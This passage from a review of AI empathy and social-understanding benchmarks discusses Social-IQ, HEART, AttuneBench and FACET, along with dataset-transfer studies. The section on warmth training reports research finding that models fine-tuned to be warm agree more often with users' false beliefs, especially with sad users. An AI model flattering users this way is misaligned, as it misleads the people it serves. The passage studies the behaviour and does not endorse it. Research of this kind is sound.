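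Even with the video, people agreed with the answer key on only 85% of the questions they chose to answer. Mori and colleagues found that some questions had options that were too similar or had no suitable option. The 95% human score on the original Social-IQ came from the easier two-option format. A person who rejects one wrong answer 95% of the time would reject all three about 86% of the time if the decisions were independent, so a figure near 85% is probably a fairer human benchmark for four options than 95%.

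GPT-4o's overall accuracy was less than five points below that of the people who watched the videos, but it almost never declined to answer and gave nearly twice as many wrong answers as they did. In a conversation, guessing wrong about why someone is upset can do more harm than asking them.

### IntentBench and other successors

IntentBench, introduced in 2025 with the model HumanOmniV2, takes 2,356 of its 2,689 questions from Social-IQ 2.0. The rest involve naming emotions or detecting lies. In *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering*, de Vries, Alameda-Pineda and colleagues (2026) checked the questions and found that many of the old problems remained.

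Almost 6% of the questions in the original Social-IQ dataset were broken. The answers marked correct included "I do not speak Spanish" and a note that the annotator had the wrong video. For another 26%, four small language models all chose the right answer from the question and options alone. Four models guessing independently would all be right on about 0.4% of questions.

IntentBench's developers had tried to make the questions harder by replacing some wrong answers with right answers to other questions about the same video, much as Guo and colleagues had done. This made no real difference for models that saw only text, but it made the changed questions harder for Qwen2.5-Omni, which also had the video and sound. Its accuracy fell from 85% to 75%. The new options often describe something that really happens in the video, so a model can't reject them as untrue. Some of them also answered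 the question correctly, leaving it with more than one right answer.

De Vries and colleagues removed the broken questions and those that all four text models had answered. They then tested Qwen2.5-Omni on the remaining 1,899 questions, where random guessing would score about 28%.

| Evidence besides the question and answers | Accuracy before training on similar questions | Accuracy after training |
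|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 62.0% |
| A written description of the video | 62.1% | 68.6% |
| The video and its sound | 63.2% | 69.5% |

After training, the model reached 62% without video or sound, and adding both raised its score by only 7.5 points. The general description helped almost as much as the video, although the program that wrote it had no access to the questions. Either many questions don't depend on fine detail, or the model is bad at finding that detail.

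With more training data, the same model reached 70.4%. HumanOmniV2, a model trained to write out its reasoning before answering, scored 66.9%. De Vries and colleagues give no human score for these questions. The nearest comparison is the human score of 77% on the Social-IQ 2.0 videos, though the questions aren't the same. All these models are small and openly available, so stronger ones may do better.

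Other successors try to provide more than a single total score. *SIV-Bench* (2025) divides its 5,455 questions about 2,792 video clips into what is visibly happening, what people think and feel, and what they will do next. Separate scores for these could show whether a model understands people's minds or only recognises smiles and gestures. *Social Genome* (Mathur, Qian and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,486 human explanations of inferences about 272 videos. The explanations cite evidence such as a facial expression or a tone of voice, so researchers can compare a model's reasons with people's. *Social Caption* (Thumu, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) also requires models to describe an interaction in their own words, with no answer options to eliminate.

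### Knowing a likely reaction and responding to it

A correct answer is some evidence of cognitive empathy if the model couldn't have found it from the options alone. Suppose a Social-IQA question described Ines's failed job application. A model that chose "disappointed" over "proud" and "bored" would know how people usually react to such news. This knowledge is useful for a chatbot but may be harder to use in a real conversation, where nobody lists the possible feelings or points out that there is one to infer.

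The answer key also records a likely reaction, which a particular person may not share. Ines might be relieved because she had never wanted to leave her current job. "Relieved" would be a wrong answer on the test, but a good listener in conversation would allow for it and perhaps ask.

None of these questions requires a reply to the person in the situation. A model could correctly choose "disappointed" and then tell Ines that she should have prepared better. Sap and colleagues found that training on Social-IQA helped BERT-large with other tasks. Its best score rose from 81% to 83% on a test of cause and effect, and from 67% to 72.5% on a test of what pronouns refer to. Both tests also have fixed answers, so these gains don't show that the training would improve a conversation.

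Wrong answers can be more informative than right ones. A model that repeatedly mistakes the loser's feelings for the winner's, or thinks someone is proud of being turned down, will probably also respond badly in conversation. Developers can use such errors to find misunderstandings before testing the model's own replies.

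## Benchmarks that score the replies of AI models

Scoring how well a model responds to people is harder than checking answers against a key, because a newly written reply has no label. Researchers can compare the reply with one a person wrote, ask people to rate it, or have another language model rate it.

### Word overlap and single ratings

Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems*, surveyed how researchers had tested 21 chatbots built for empathetic dialogue, 13 of them trained on EmpatheticDialogues. For 12 of the 21, the developers used BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases a reply shares with a human reference reply. Word overlap suits translation better than conversation, where very different replies can be equally good. For example, the reference might be Omar's "You worked so hard for that. Do you want to talk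 about it?" The reply "You worked so hard for that? I don't want to talk about it" shares 11 of its 13 words with the reference. "Oh no, after all those weeks of preparing!" shares none, although it is much kinder.

Most developers also asked people to rate replies, but usually showed them one reply at a time and collected a single empathy score. Lee and colleagues imagine a program that answers every sad message with "I'm sorry to hear that" and every happy one with "I'm happy to hear that". Raters who each see one of these replies could find it empathetic, relevant and fluent, and would not notice that the program has only two replies.

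Some chatbots give the same reply to many different prompts. Lee and colleagues ran nine chatbots on 5,255 prompts from EmpatheticDialogues, for which the human Listeners had written 5,201 different replies. CEM produced only 795 different replies, and KEMP, MoEL and SEEK each produced about 1,000 or fewer. MIME and EmoCause came much closer to the human total, with over 4,700 each.

Lee and colleagues also measured how specific the replies were, using the rarity of their words. If a collection has R replies and c of them contain a word, the word's rarity is

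IDF = log(R / c)

They rescaled this so that the most common word scores 0 and the rarest scores 1, then averaged over the words in each reply. For example, if the most common word appears in 500 of 1,000 replies and the rarest in one, "sorry", in 400 replies, would score 0.04, and "landlord", in two, would score 0.89. Every system's replies were less specific than those of the human Listeners, and four systems' replies were less specific than those of the original EmpatheticDialogues chatbot. Word rarity is a crude measure, since a reply with rare words would score well even if it were irrelevant to the user's problem. But the results agree with the evidence of repetition, and newer systems were not consistently better than older ones on either measure.

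None of the nine is a general-purpose language model, so this comparison can't show how a model such as GPT-4o would have done.

### People and models answering the same messages

*HEART* (2026) compares replies written by people and by AI models. Researchers from three universities and Hippocratic AI, a healthcare company, took 280 moments from ESConv, a set of typed support conversations between paid workers. They added 20 in which a language model had rewritten the help-seeker's messages to make them hostile. For each moment, three people from a pool of 12 crowd workers and clinicians wrote the next reply, and so did 16 models. All were instructed to write one to three sentences.

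Raters then saw two replies without knowing who had written them and chose the more supportive one. Five of the 15 raters judged each pair, although a diagram in the paper shows only eight raters. In comparisons between a person's reply and a model's, they preferred the model's 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%. The rest were ties, even though raters had to pick a winner according to the methods section. Excluding ties, models won 57% of the time.

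To rank the writers, the researchers gave each one a strength θ, chosen so that the probability of writer i beating writer j fits the results:

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

They converted these strengths to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, with an average of 1500. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

| Writer | Elo rating | Win rate according to model judges |
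|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1612 | 85.9% |
| Polaris 4.0 | 1604 | 80.1% |
| GPT-o3 | 1588 | 79.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1562 | 69.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 1553 | 62.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1541 | 62.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1539 | 62.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1532 | 59.4% |
| Best human reply | 1510 | 53.0% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 1504 | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 1496 | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1478 | 39.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1471 | 45.2% |
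| Llama 4 Maverick | 1441 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1428 | 25.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1415 | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1385 | 13.8% |
| Original ESConv reply | 1343 | 11.2% |

The human row appears to use the best of the three human replies to each message, so the eight models ranked above it beat a fairly strong standard. However, the paper is inconsistent about whether people, model judges or both produced the Elo ratings. The 57% figure, which averages over strong and weak models, is therefore the safest evidence that people like the models' replies.

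Hippocratic AI also makes Polaris 4.0, which came second. The paper recommends that voice assistants respond in about half a second and notes that Polaris is the only model above the human baseline that does. A replication by researchers without a product in the ranking would be useful.

In the 20 hostile conversations, the best models only matched the human writers. The models tended to keep reassuring the person, while the human writers more often pointed out the tension or set a boundary. The sample is small, but hostile conversations are a sensible place to look for weaknesses because a polite template is least likely to work on someone who is angry with the chatbot.

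### Spoken replies

A voice assistant also has to hear how someone speaks and choose a suitable tone for its answer. *AEQ-Bench* (Luo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests both with 1,885 items, each with a short written context and a recorded sentence. Some items place the same recording in different contexts, so "Then just give him some money" could refer to a struggling relative or a political candidate. Others keep the context and words the same but change the speaker's tone, which can be amused, disgusted, angry or neutral. A GPT model wrote the contexts, and annotators revised the roughly 30% that didn't fit.

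The nine models were GPT-4o's audio version, Qwen3-Omni, Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen2-Audio, Qwen-Audio, SALMONN, LLaMA-Omni2, Audio Flamingo 3 and Baichuan-Omni-1.5. Luo and colleagues collected spoken replies from five of them. GPT-5-mini scored how much each model changed its wording between versions of an item, from 1 (no difference) to 6 (fully adapted). For a sample of 180 cases, twelve student annotators rated how supportive the voices sounded, from 1 (good) to 3 (poor).

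| Model | Change in wording when the context changed (MELD clips) | Change in wording when the speaker's tone changed | Human rating of the voice, MELD clips | Human rating of the voice, clips with varied tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio | 4.85 | 2.17 | 1.46 | 1.90 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 5.14 | 2.77 | 1.13 | 1.28 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 4.38 | 2.34 | 1.15 | 1.41 |
| LLaMA-Omni2 | 4.81 | 2.70 | 1.67 | 2.32 |
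| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 5.15 | 3.08 | 1.73 | 1.95 |

The models adapted their replies well to a new context but barely changed them for a new tone. GPT-4o scored about 2 for tone, which means that its replies to an angry speaker and an amused one had the same content with small changes of wording. The older Qwen-Audio scored 4.63 for tone, but largely because it described the recording instead of replying to the speaker.

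Luo and colleagues also conclude that the models lack empathy in their own tone of voice and often speak flatly. But in the table, people rated the voices of both Qwen-Omni models as close to good. Better evidence of flatness is that the researchers tried to score the emotion in the voices and gave up because most replies sounded neutral. A calm, neutral voice may suit someone who is anxious, but it is a poor response to good news. The finding may not apply to newer voice models, as GPT-4o dates from 2024.

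### Conversations labelled by the user

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings from the users themselves, whereas HEART and AEQ-Bench used outside raters. Eleven adults in the United States held 200 conversations with eight models, without knowing which one they were talking to. Topics ranged from money and politics to friends and hobbies. The users could tag changes in their mood as they talked. Afterwards they reviewed every turn and answered at least ten yes-or-no questions about what the model had done and what they would have preferred. The model then used those answers to write a second reply, and the user wrote an ideal one. Finally, the user compared these two replies and the original in pairs.

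Lubrano and colleagues had 11 models predict the user's labels for these conversations and write their own replies. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Mistral Large, Grok 4, Qwen 2.5 72B and MiMo v2 Pro.

| Task | Best model | At or near the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the reply the user preferred (guessing gives 0.50) | Opus 4.7, 0.646 | Qwen 2.5 72B |
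| Predict the user's answers to yes-or-no questions | Mistral Large, 0.827 | Opus 4.7, 0.767 |
| Name the emotions the user tagged, with credit for near misses | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.278 | Mistral Large, 0.227 |
| Predict the user's ratings of the whole conversation | Qwen 2.5 72B, 81.6% | Sonnet 4.6, 69.8% |
| Write a reply, scored by Mistral Large | Opus 4.6, 0.844 | Qwen 2.5 72B, 0.691 |

Each task has a different top model, and several of these models rank near the bottom on another task. The combined scores don't show these differences, ranging only from 50.1 out of 100 for Grok 4 to 54.3 for Opus 4.6. Lubrano and colleagues conclude that emotional intelligence in these models consists of largely separate skills. Measurement noise, which can also make related skills look separate, is unlikely to fully explain the result, because the two measures of emotion prediction correlated at 0.62.

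The preference task may partly test whether a model can recognise human writing, because two of every three comparisons include the reply that the user wrote, which users presumably tended to like. Opus 4.6, which came second on this task, was also the only model that slightly favoured human-edited replies over its own drafts. Five models did slightly worse than chance at putting the three replies in the user's order of preference, most clearly GPT-5.4, Qwen 2.5 72B and Grok 4.

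The task is difficult for people too. In a pilot with seven conversations, three annotators picked the user's preferred reply between 50% and 72% of the time, so the best models are within the human range. With only 11 users, a few people's tastes could affect the rankings. Models were worse at following the emotions of the five users with a mental health diagnosis (0.20 against 0.31). This difference is worth testing on a larger group.

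### Recognising a feeling and answering it

*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar separation between answering questions about emotions and replying to people. Its benchmark, FACET, has 480 items in English and Chinese. In the 300 items with fixed answers, the model must name an open or hidden emotion, predict a reaction, choose a tactful response or grade a suicide risk. In the other 180, the model replies to someone describing a problem, and Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the replies in pairs to produce Elo ratings. The table shows the English results.

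| Model | Questions with fixed answers | Replies, overall Elo | Replies, sounding natural | Replies, helping the person cope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.4% | 1041 | 1087 | 567 |
| GPT-5 | 53.8% | 949 | 604 | 1474 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.4% | 1079 | 1046 | 1063 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 49.7% | 1080 | 1068 | 962 |
| Grok 4 | 47.1% | 1089 | 1180 | 957 |
| Kimi K2 | 46.9% | 1263 | 1339 | 1602 |
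| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 1164 | 1168 | 1231 |
| GLM-4.5 | 43.7% | 1150 | 1084 | 1112 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.8% | 891 | 858 | 740 |

The models that answered the most questions correctly did not write the best replies. The rank correlation between the first two columns of scores is about -0.3, and about the same in Chinese. With only nine models, neither figure differs reliably from zero. These results show that the question scores predict the reply scores poorly, but not that the two skills conflict.

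One problem with the question scores is that several tasks required a model to match the experts' choice exactly from a list of 62 emotions. In one example, most models chose "grievance" where the experts had chosen "aversion/dissatisfaction". The best English score for hidden emotions was only 38%, but some of the errors are probably differences in vocabulary.

A model's ranking can depend heavily on its instructions. GPT-5 ranked first of 16 models in HEART, which limited every reply to three sentences. In FACET, it ranked eighth of nine for English replies and last for Chinese ones. There, it often moved quickly from sympathy to a list of solutions, and the judge penalised long replies and stiff formatting. A developer could fix much of this with one line of instructions, so the low rating reflects GPT-5's default style more than its ability.

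EmoBench (2024) uses multiple-choice questions about what someone feels and why, and about the most effective response to a dilemma. In *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning*, Sreedar, Pillay and Patade (2026) trained the small model Mistral 7B on synthetic questions that imitate EmoBench. The model's score rose from 10.5 to 20.5 on understanding emotions and from 40.5 to 60.0 on choosing responses, but they didn't test whether the model wrote better replies. EQ-Bench 3 (2025) instead tests models in role-plays of several turns, such as a relationship conflict or a dispute at work.

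### How far model judges agree with people

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many of these scores come from model judges. On short written replies, model judges can be about as reliable as an additional human rater. In HEART, judges from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families agreed with people on 78.7% of 1,125 comparisons, while people agreed with each other on 79.5%. Random guessing would produce about 50% agreement.

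Agreement between people and judges was lower than this average, at 61.3%, in difficult cases where the human raters were divided and the judges' own scores were mixed. When judges and people disagreed, the judges more often favoured warm replies that could have been addressed to anyone. Lee and colleagues found the same weakness in older chatbots, so developers who train a model to score well with such judges could bring it back.

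Using several AI judges may not help much. The judges in HEART agreed with each other 86% of the time, more often than they agreed with people. If all three favor generic warmth, a majority vote will also favor it.

A judge may also be biased if it is one of the models being tested, as Gemini 2.5 Pro was in FACET and Mistral Large was in AttuneBench. Gemini ranked its own English replies only seventh, so it didn't obviously favour itself, but a judge could still favour other models with similar habits. Irrelevant features of a reply sometimes affect the scores too. When Lubrano and colleagues gave Opus 4.7 extra information about the users, the score Mistral gave Opus's replies fell from 0.84 to 0.51, probably because of the output's format.

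Speech is harder for judges to score. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-4o's audio version agreed with people on 88.7% of comparisons between two voices, slightly more than people agreed with each other (86.5%). But a judge that gives two voices the same rating counts as agreeing with people unless people's ratings of the two differ by more than one point on the three-point scale. A judge that called every voice "good" would get a high score. Qwen2.5-Omni came close to doing so with GPT-4o's voice, giving it an average of about 1.1 on all three types of recording, where people gave 1.4 to 1.9.

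On a five-point scale, agreement between the model judges and people was only 43%. People preferred the voices of the Qwen-Omni models to GPT-4o's, but the model judges rated GPT-4o's higher. Luo and colleagues also gave the judge a written description of each voice. The descriptions were too flattering, and when the researchers asked for objective ones, the scores became too low. For now, developers can use these judges to reject a clearly bad voice but need human listeners to choose between two good ones.

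### Do raters reward warmth over usefulness?

Raters in these studies read or hear a reply but never learn what happened next, so they may prefer a reply that sounds caring to one that would help more. The HEART researchers accept much of this objection. They say that a slightly awkward reply that tells someone a hard truth might do more good than a pleasant one, and that their benchmark measures how empathetic a reply seems to outsiders.

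Qualities other than warmth also seem to count. GPT-5 won more comparisons in HEART than any other model, but the judges didn't rate it the warmest. It scored 69 for acknowledging feelings and 91 for responding to the details of the situation, whereas Polaris scored 79 and 77. When human raters explained their choices, they mentioned practical next steps as well as feelings.

FACET gives the objection more support. In English, GPT-5 came second for helping people cope but last for sounding natural and for matching the person's mood. In one of FACET's examples, a person must decide quickly about their father's risky heart surgery. That person might well prefer GPT-5's help to a more natural but less useful reply, yet GPT-5's overall rating is the second lowest. To settle the question, researchers would need to follow users and find out whether they felt better, made a decision or solved the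 problem.

### What happens when developers train for warmth

If ratings favour warmth, developers have a reason to train for it. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tests what else this training changes. The researchers took 3,667 pairs of messages from real chatbot conversations and had each reply rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten pairs.

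The warm models made more mistakes on questions with known answers. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is considerably higher than these average increases.

Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks to the questions, such as an expression of sadness or a wrong guess at the answer.

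| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm model, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.8 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Subtracting the 6.8 points for plain questions from the 11 points for false beliefs removes the errors that the warm models would have made anyway. This leaves about four points for their extra tendency to agree with the user (sycophancy). The increase for sadness is more worrying for a support service, because sad people are the ones a warm chatbot is meant to help.

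Several checks suggest that warmth caused the additional errors. The researchers also trained two models on the same conversations in a cold style, and these models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm replies were shorter, but allowing for length barely changed the result. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so developers who relied on those tests could have missed the problem.

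The study doesn't show that a warm model has to be less accurate. The researchers rewarded only warmth, while a developer could train for warmth and accuracy together. Instructing two of the models to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects than training them to be warm. The version published in *Nature* in April 2026 has a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, and the researchers write in its abstract that warmth "can undermine" performance. All five models are older than the leaders in HEART and AttuneBench, so researchers need to repeat the test on newer ones.

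The effect still matters for anyone who ranks chatbots by empathy. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), replies from most models state that coughing doesn't prevent a heart attack, while a warm model's reply calls coughing "an interesting response". A rater who scored only the tone might prefer the second answer. Benchmarks could detect this by putting factual questions into emotional conversations and scoring each reply for both kindness and accuracy.

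## Whether the datasets measure the same thing

In AttuneBench, a model could lead on one test of emotional intelligence and come near the bottom on another. Whole datasets may also differ in what they measure. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is named after, and one way to check this is to compare tests that share a name. If two datasets both measure empathy, training a model on one should improve its performance on the other.

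### Missing definitions

For a 2022 review, Lahnala and colleagues classified 48 papers on empathy, mostly from the main archive of computational linguistics, by how the papers defined and measured it. Eight papers had no definition, ten left readers to infer one from the task, and another ten were vague, for example using "empathy" and "sympathy" interchangeably. Only 17 based their definition on a theory.

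The measurements were even narrower. Researchers in 19 of the 48 papers used a single label or rating that covered only emotional empathy, while those in 11 also covered cognitive empathy. The typical system recognised a user's emotion and answered in a matching tone. Lahnala and colleagues argue that this focus has displaced the work of figuring out how a situation looks to the other person.

One of their examples comes from a textbook on motivational interviewing. A patient who has had a heart attack is avoiding exercise and says that feeling pain is frightening. The counsellor answers, "It reminds you of your heart attack." The reply shows that the counsellor knows why the pain is frightening, but a rating of warmth would not capture this because the reply contains no emotion word and no comfort.

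Psychology offers no ready-made solution. People can feel upset after reading a sad article without considering anyone else's point of view, so a questionnaire about their feelings may measure something other than empathy. Some psychologists therefore tell participants to imagine how the person in the story feels. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* cites a survey of psychological research that found inconsistent definitions of empathy and measurements that often fit those definitions poorly.

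### Eighteen tasks in 306 pairs

*Muddy Waters*, published in 2025 by the four researchers who wrote the 2022 review, tests whether these differences matter in practice. It covers 18 prediction tasks from nine English datasets. The datasets are not fully independent, since three of them label conversations from EmpatheticDialogues in different ways. The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, on each task alone. They kept the original model fixed and trained only some small added layers, called an adapter, and an output layer that predicts the label. This gave a baseline score for each task.
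2. They then took the adapter from one task, removed its output layer, added a new adapter and output layer, and trained the result on a second task.
3. They compared the score on the second task with its baseline and tested whether the difference could be chance.

Each of the 18 tasks served as preparation for the other 17, which makes 306 pairs.

Two of the researchers also rated every task from 1 to 5 on how finely it defined empathy and how closely its labels followed that definition. They agreed well on both (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 and 0.83), but less on a third rating of how likely the setting was to bring out empathy (0.46).

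The researchers then sorted the tasks into three groups. Direct tasks involve predicting specific parts of empathy, abstract tasks reduce empathy to a broader score, and adjacent tasks involve predicting something related, such as emotion. The table shows examples, with the average of the two raters' scores.

| Task | What the label records | Detail of definition | Fit of labels | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
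| NewsEssay, empathy | The reader's own feelings, from several questions | 5 | 4.5 | Direct |
| EmpatheticDialogues, response intents | What the Listener was trying to do | 4.5 | 5 | Direct |
| Condolences on Reddit | One empathy score per reply | 5 | 2 | Abstract |
| EPITOME, each mechanism | None, weak or strong | 3 | 3 | Abstract |
| EmpatheticDialogues, role | Whether the Speaker or the Listener wrote the text | 1.5 | 1 | Adjacent |

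The condolence task shows why the two ratings can differ. Its annotators considered six aspects of the person's situation, such as how unpleasant it was and who was responsible, but then reduced them to one number. The grouping is debatable in places. For example, outsiders also gave each turn in Empathic Conversations a single empathy score, but that task is in the direct group.

### Rare gains and frequent harm

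Statistically significant gains were rare, and significant losses were much more common. Direct tasks were the most likely to help another task and the least likely to harm one. No preparation significantly improved performance on any abstract task.

The next table shows the range of results for five tasks. Scores are F1, except for condolences, where they are correlations.

| Second task | Trained alone | After the best preparation | After the worst preparation |
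|---|---|---|---|
| EPITOME, interpretations | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| EPITOME, explorations | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| EmpatheticDialogues, emotion word | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| NewsEssay, emotion word | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Condolences on Reddit | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Some results are consistent with the idea that training on one dataset helps with another when their labels are similar. Models learned to label emotions in NewsEssay best when they were first trained to label emotions in EmpatheticDialogues, even though one dataset contains essays and the other chats. The reverse didn't help, probably because EmpatheticDialogues already had over 76,000 examples, so training first on NewsEssay's 2,700 could add little even if the labels measure the same thing.

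Other results are harder to explain by what the labels mean. Models were best at spotting explorations in EPITOME, which are mostly questions, after first being trained to predict how distressed people felt after reading the news. The fall from 0.39 to 0.04 looks more like a failed training run than a conflict between two ideas of empathy, since that score was at least 0.36 after every other preparatory task.

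The most informative comparison may be within EPITOME, because its three labels describe the same Reddit replies. First training a model on emotional reactions or explorations lowered its score for interpretations from 0.63 to 0.56. Differences in website, language or annotators can't explain that drop. It suggests that learning to recognise warmth or questions does little to help a model recognise understanding, although the extra training itself may also have lowered the score.

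The researchers also halved the training data for the second task to see whether preparation could replace the missing labels. Preparation sometimes kept the score close to the full-data baseline, but they found no substantial evidence that direct tasks were better for this purpose.

### Which properties predicted transfer

To find out why some pairs did better than others, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted the change in score from 12 properties of each pair. They then shuffled one property at a time, much as Gat and colleagues had shuffled the videos in Social-IQ, and measured how much worse the predictions became.

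| Property of the pair | Loss of predictive power (R²) when shuffled |
|---|---|
| Detail of the definition | 0.40 |
| Fit between labels and definition | 0.29 |
| Source of the data, such as Reddit or Twitter | 0.23 |
| Setting, such as a conversation or an essay | 0.18 |
| Number of examples | 0.03 |
| Similarity of the texts | 0.001 |

The result is surprising because earlier research on a wider range of language tasks found that dataset size and similarity were useful predictors. The researchers conclude that work on empathy needs precise, multi-part definitions and labels that follow them.

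The advice is sensible, but this analysis supports it less strongly than it appears to. The 306 pairs reuse the same 18 tasks, and the researchers divided the pairs at random, so the tasks used to test the statistical model were nearly always in its training data too. A task's ratings can also identify it. For example, only the condolence task scored 5 for its definition and 2 for its labels. The model could therefore have learned which tasks are easily harmed, rather than that good definitions help. Testing it on tasks left out of its training data would distinguish between these explanations.

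The experiment also used only one small model, English text and two raters from the research team. A current language model has already been trained on a great deal of supportive conversation, so it might gain even less from preparation, or lose less. None of the tasks required a model to write a reply, so the results don't show which dataset would make a chatbot more empathetic.

### From MELD to IEMOCAP

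Tests on recorded speech and video offer a useful comparison for these losses. IEMOCAP and MELD both contain observer labels for the emotion displayed in English dialogue. The two are much closer in what they measure than the empathy datasets are, so transfer between them should be easier.

Researchers have tested this with the four emotions the datasets share: happiness, sadness, anger and neutral. *MERBench* (2024) describes a system that used text, audio and video, while the system in *M4SER* (2025) used speech and automatic transcripts. In *VoxEmo* (2026), Zhang, Chou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts speech. The table shows the three systems' scores on IEMOCAP.

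| Test | Measure | Trained on MELD | Trained on IEMOCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MERBench* | Weighted F1 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| *M4SER* | Accuracy, averaged over the four emotions | 62% | 80% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Macro F1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The first two systems' performance dropped a lot, while Qwen2-Audio's barely dropped. One possible reason is that Qwen2-Audio had learned more about emotional speech before the experiment. Another is that its training data, which its developers haven't disclosed, may have included IEMOCAP. Its best macro F1 on IEMOCAP was 0.58 before fine-tuning, and part of what it learned from training on MELD may have been the required answer format.

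Transfer in the other direction was poor. The *M4SER* system, trained on IEMOCAP, was 57% accurate on MELD utterances labelled with the four emotions the datasets share. About 57% of those utterances are neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have been equally accurate. The system had still learned something, since its weighted F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.41 for that program.

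Qwen2-Audio's macro F1 on MELD was 0.25 after training on IEMOCAP, compared with 0.39 after training on MELD. The test kept all seven of MELD's emotions, but the IEMOCAP training data had only four. A model that never predicted the three missing labels couldn't score above 4/7, or 0.57, however well it recognised the other four. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor result to the missing labels.

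### What poor transfer proves

If a model scores much lower on a second dataset than on the one it was trained on, it has learned something specific to the first. This is a useful warning for developers, because a high score on IEMOCAP evidently doesn't guarantee a good one on a sitcom, let alone on a customer call. But the drop in score doesn't show what the model learned. It may have learned what the labels mean in the first dataset, or some other feature of that dataset.

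The datasets also differ in how much punctuation helps a model recognize emotion. MELD's text comes from scripts, which have plenty of exclamation marks. *MERBench* reports that removing exclamation marks, question marks and ellipses lowered one text model's weighted F1 from 0.59 to 0.51 on MELD but left it at 0.66 on IEMOCAP. A model trained on MELD can therefore learn to rely on punctuation cues that are of little use elsewhere.

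Language is a less convincing explanation for the loss between MELD and IEMOCAP. In the same study, a system trained on MER-MULTI, a Chinese dataset, scored 0.60 on IEMOCAP, while one trained on MELD, which is in English like IEMOCAP, scored 0.49. The researchers had translated the English transcripts into Chinese, so only the speech differed in language. Even so, sharing a spoken language with IEMOCAP did not make MELD the better training set.

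A few examples from the new dataset can recover much of the lost accuracy. With 60 labelled IEMOCAP utterances for each emotion, 240 in all, the *M4SER* system's accuracy rose from 62% to 76%, which closed about three quarters of the gap. If "angry" or "sad" had entirely different meanings in the two datasets, so few examples would probably not have helped this much. The system had apparently learned something useful from MELD and needed to adjust to new speakers, microphones and labelling habits.

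These results make the 306 empathy pairs harder to interpret. Transfer can fail between two datasets that measure nearly the same thing, so failure between two empathy datasets doesn't prove that they measure different things. Successful transfer doesn't prove that they measure the same thing either, because a model could transfer well by detecting cheerfulness if the raters of both datasets rewarded a cheerful tone.

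To test the labels themselves, researchers need to apply different labels to the same conversations. Empathic Conversations comes closest to doing this. Its self-reports, partner reports and observer labels correlate weakly, which is stronger evidence of a mismatch than any of the transfer results because the text and speakers stayed the same. A useful next step would be to label one set of replies under several schemes, including EPITOME, and collect the recipients' own ratings of those replies.

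### The case for narrow labels

A label can be useful without capturing empathy as a whole. Someone who builds software for training counsellors may want to know how often a trainee asks about feelings or gives advice without permission. A dataset that labels only those behaviours can support the software even if it doesn't transfer to other tasks.

Narrow labels can also be more reliable. Kumar and colleagues found a gap in reliability between EPITOME's explorations and interpretations, and similar gaps in other schemes. Their experts agreed well on whether a reply gave practical advice (weighted kappa of 0.77) or encouraged the other person to say more (0.69), but less on whether it demonstrated understanding (0.43).

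This argument is limited because the behaviours that are easy to label may not be the ones that matter most. The counsellor's remark about the heart attack would score zero on a scale that counted only questions, advice and expressions of sympathy. A chatbot trained only on those labels might never learn to make such a remark, even though the labels are reliable.

Adding more labels doesn't necessarily solve this. One scheme that Kumar and colleagues tested has nine ratings, including how much a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. For eight of the nine, the other ratings accounted for over 90% of the variation in the experts' scores. The experts were mostly repeating one overall judgement across the ratings, so a definition with many parts is useful only if raters can tell the parts apart.

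*Muddy Waters* ends its discussion by asking whether "empathy" is the right name for what a particular system needs to detect or produce. A plainer name would often do. If a dataset labels questions about feelings, its builders can call it a dataset of questions about feelings, and a good score will then support a claim about asking such questions rather than about empathy.

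## Which people, languages and situations are missing

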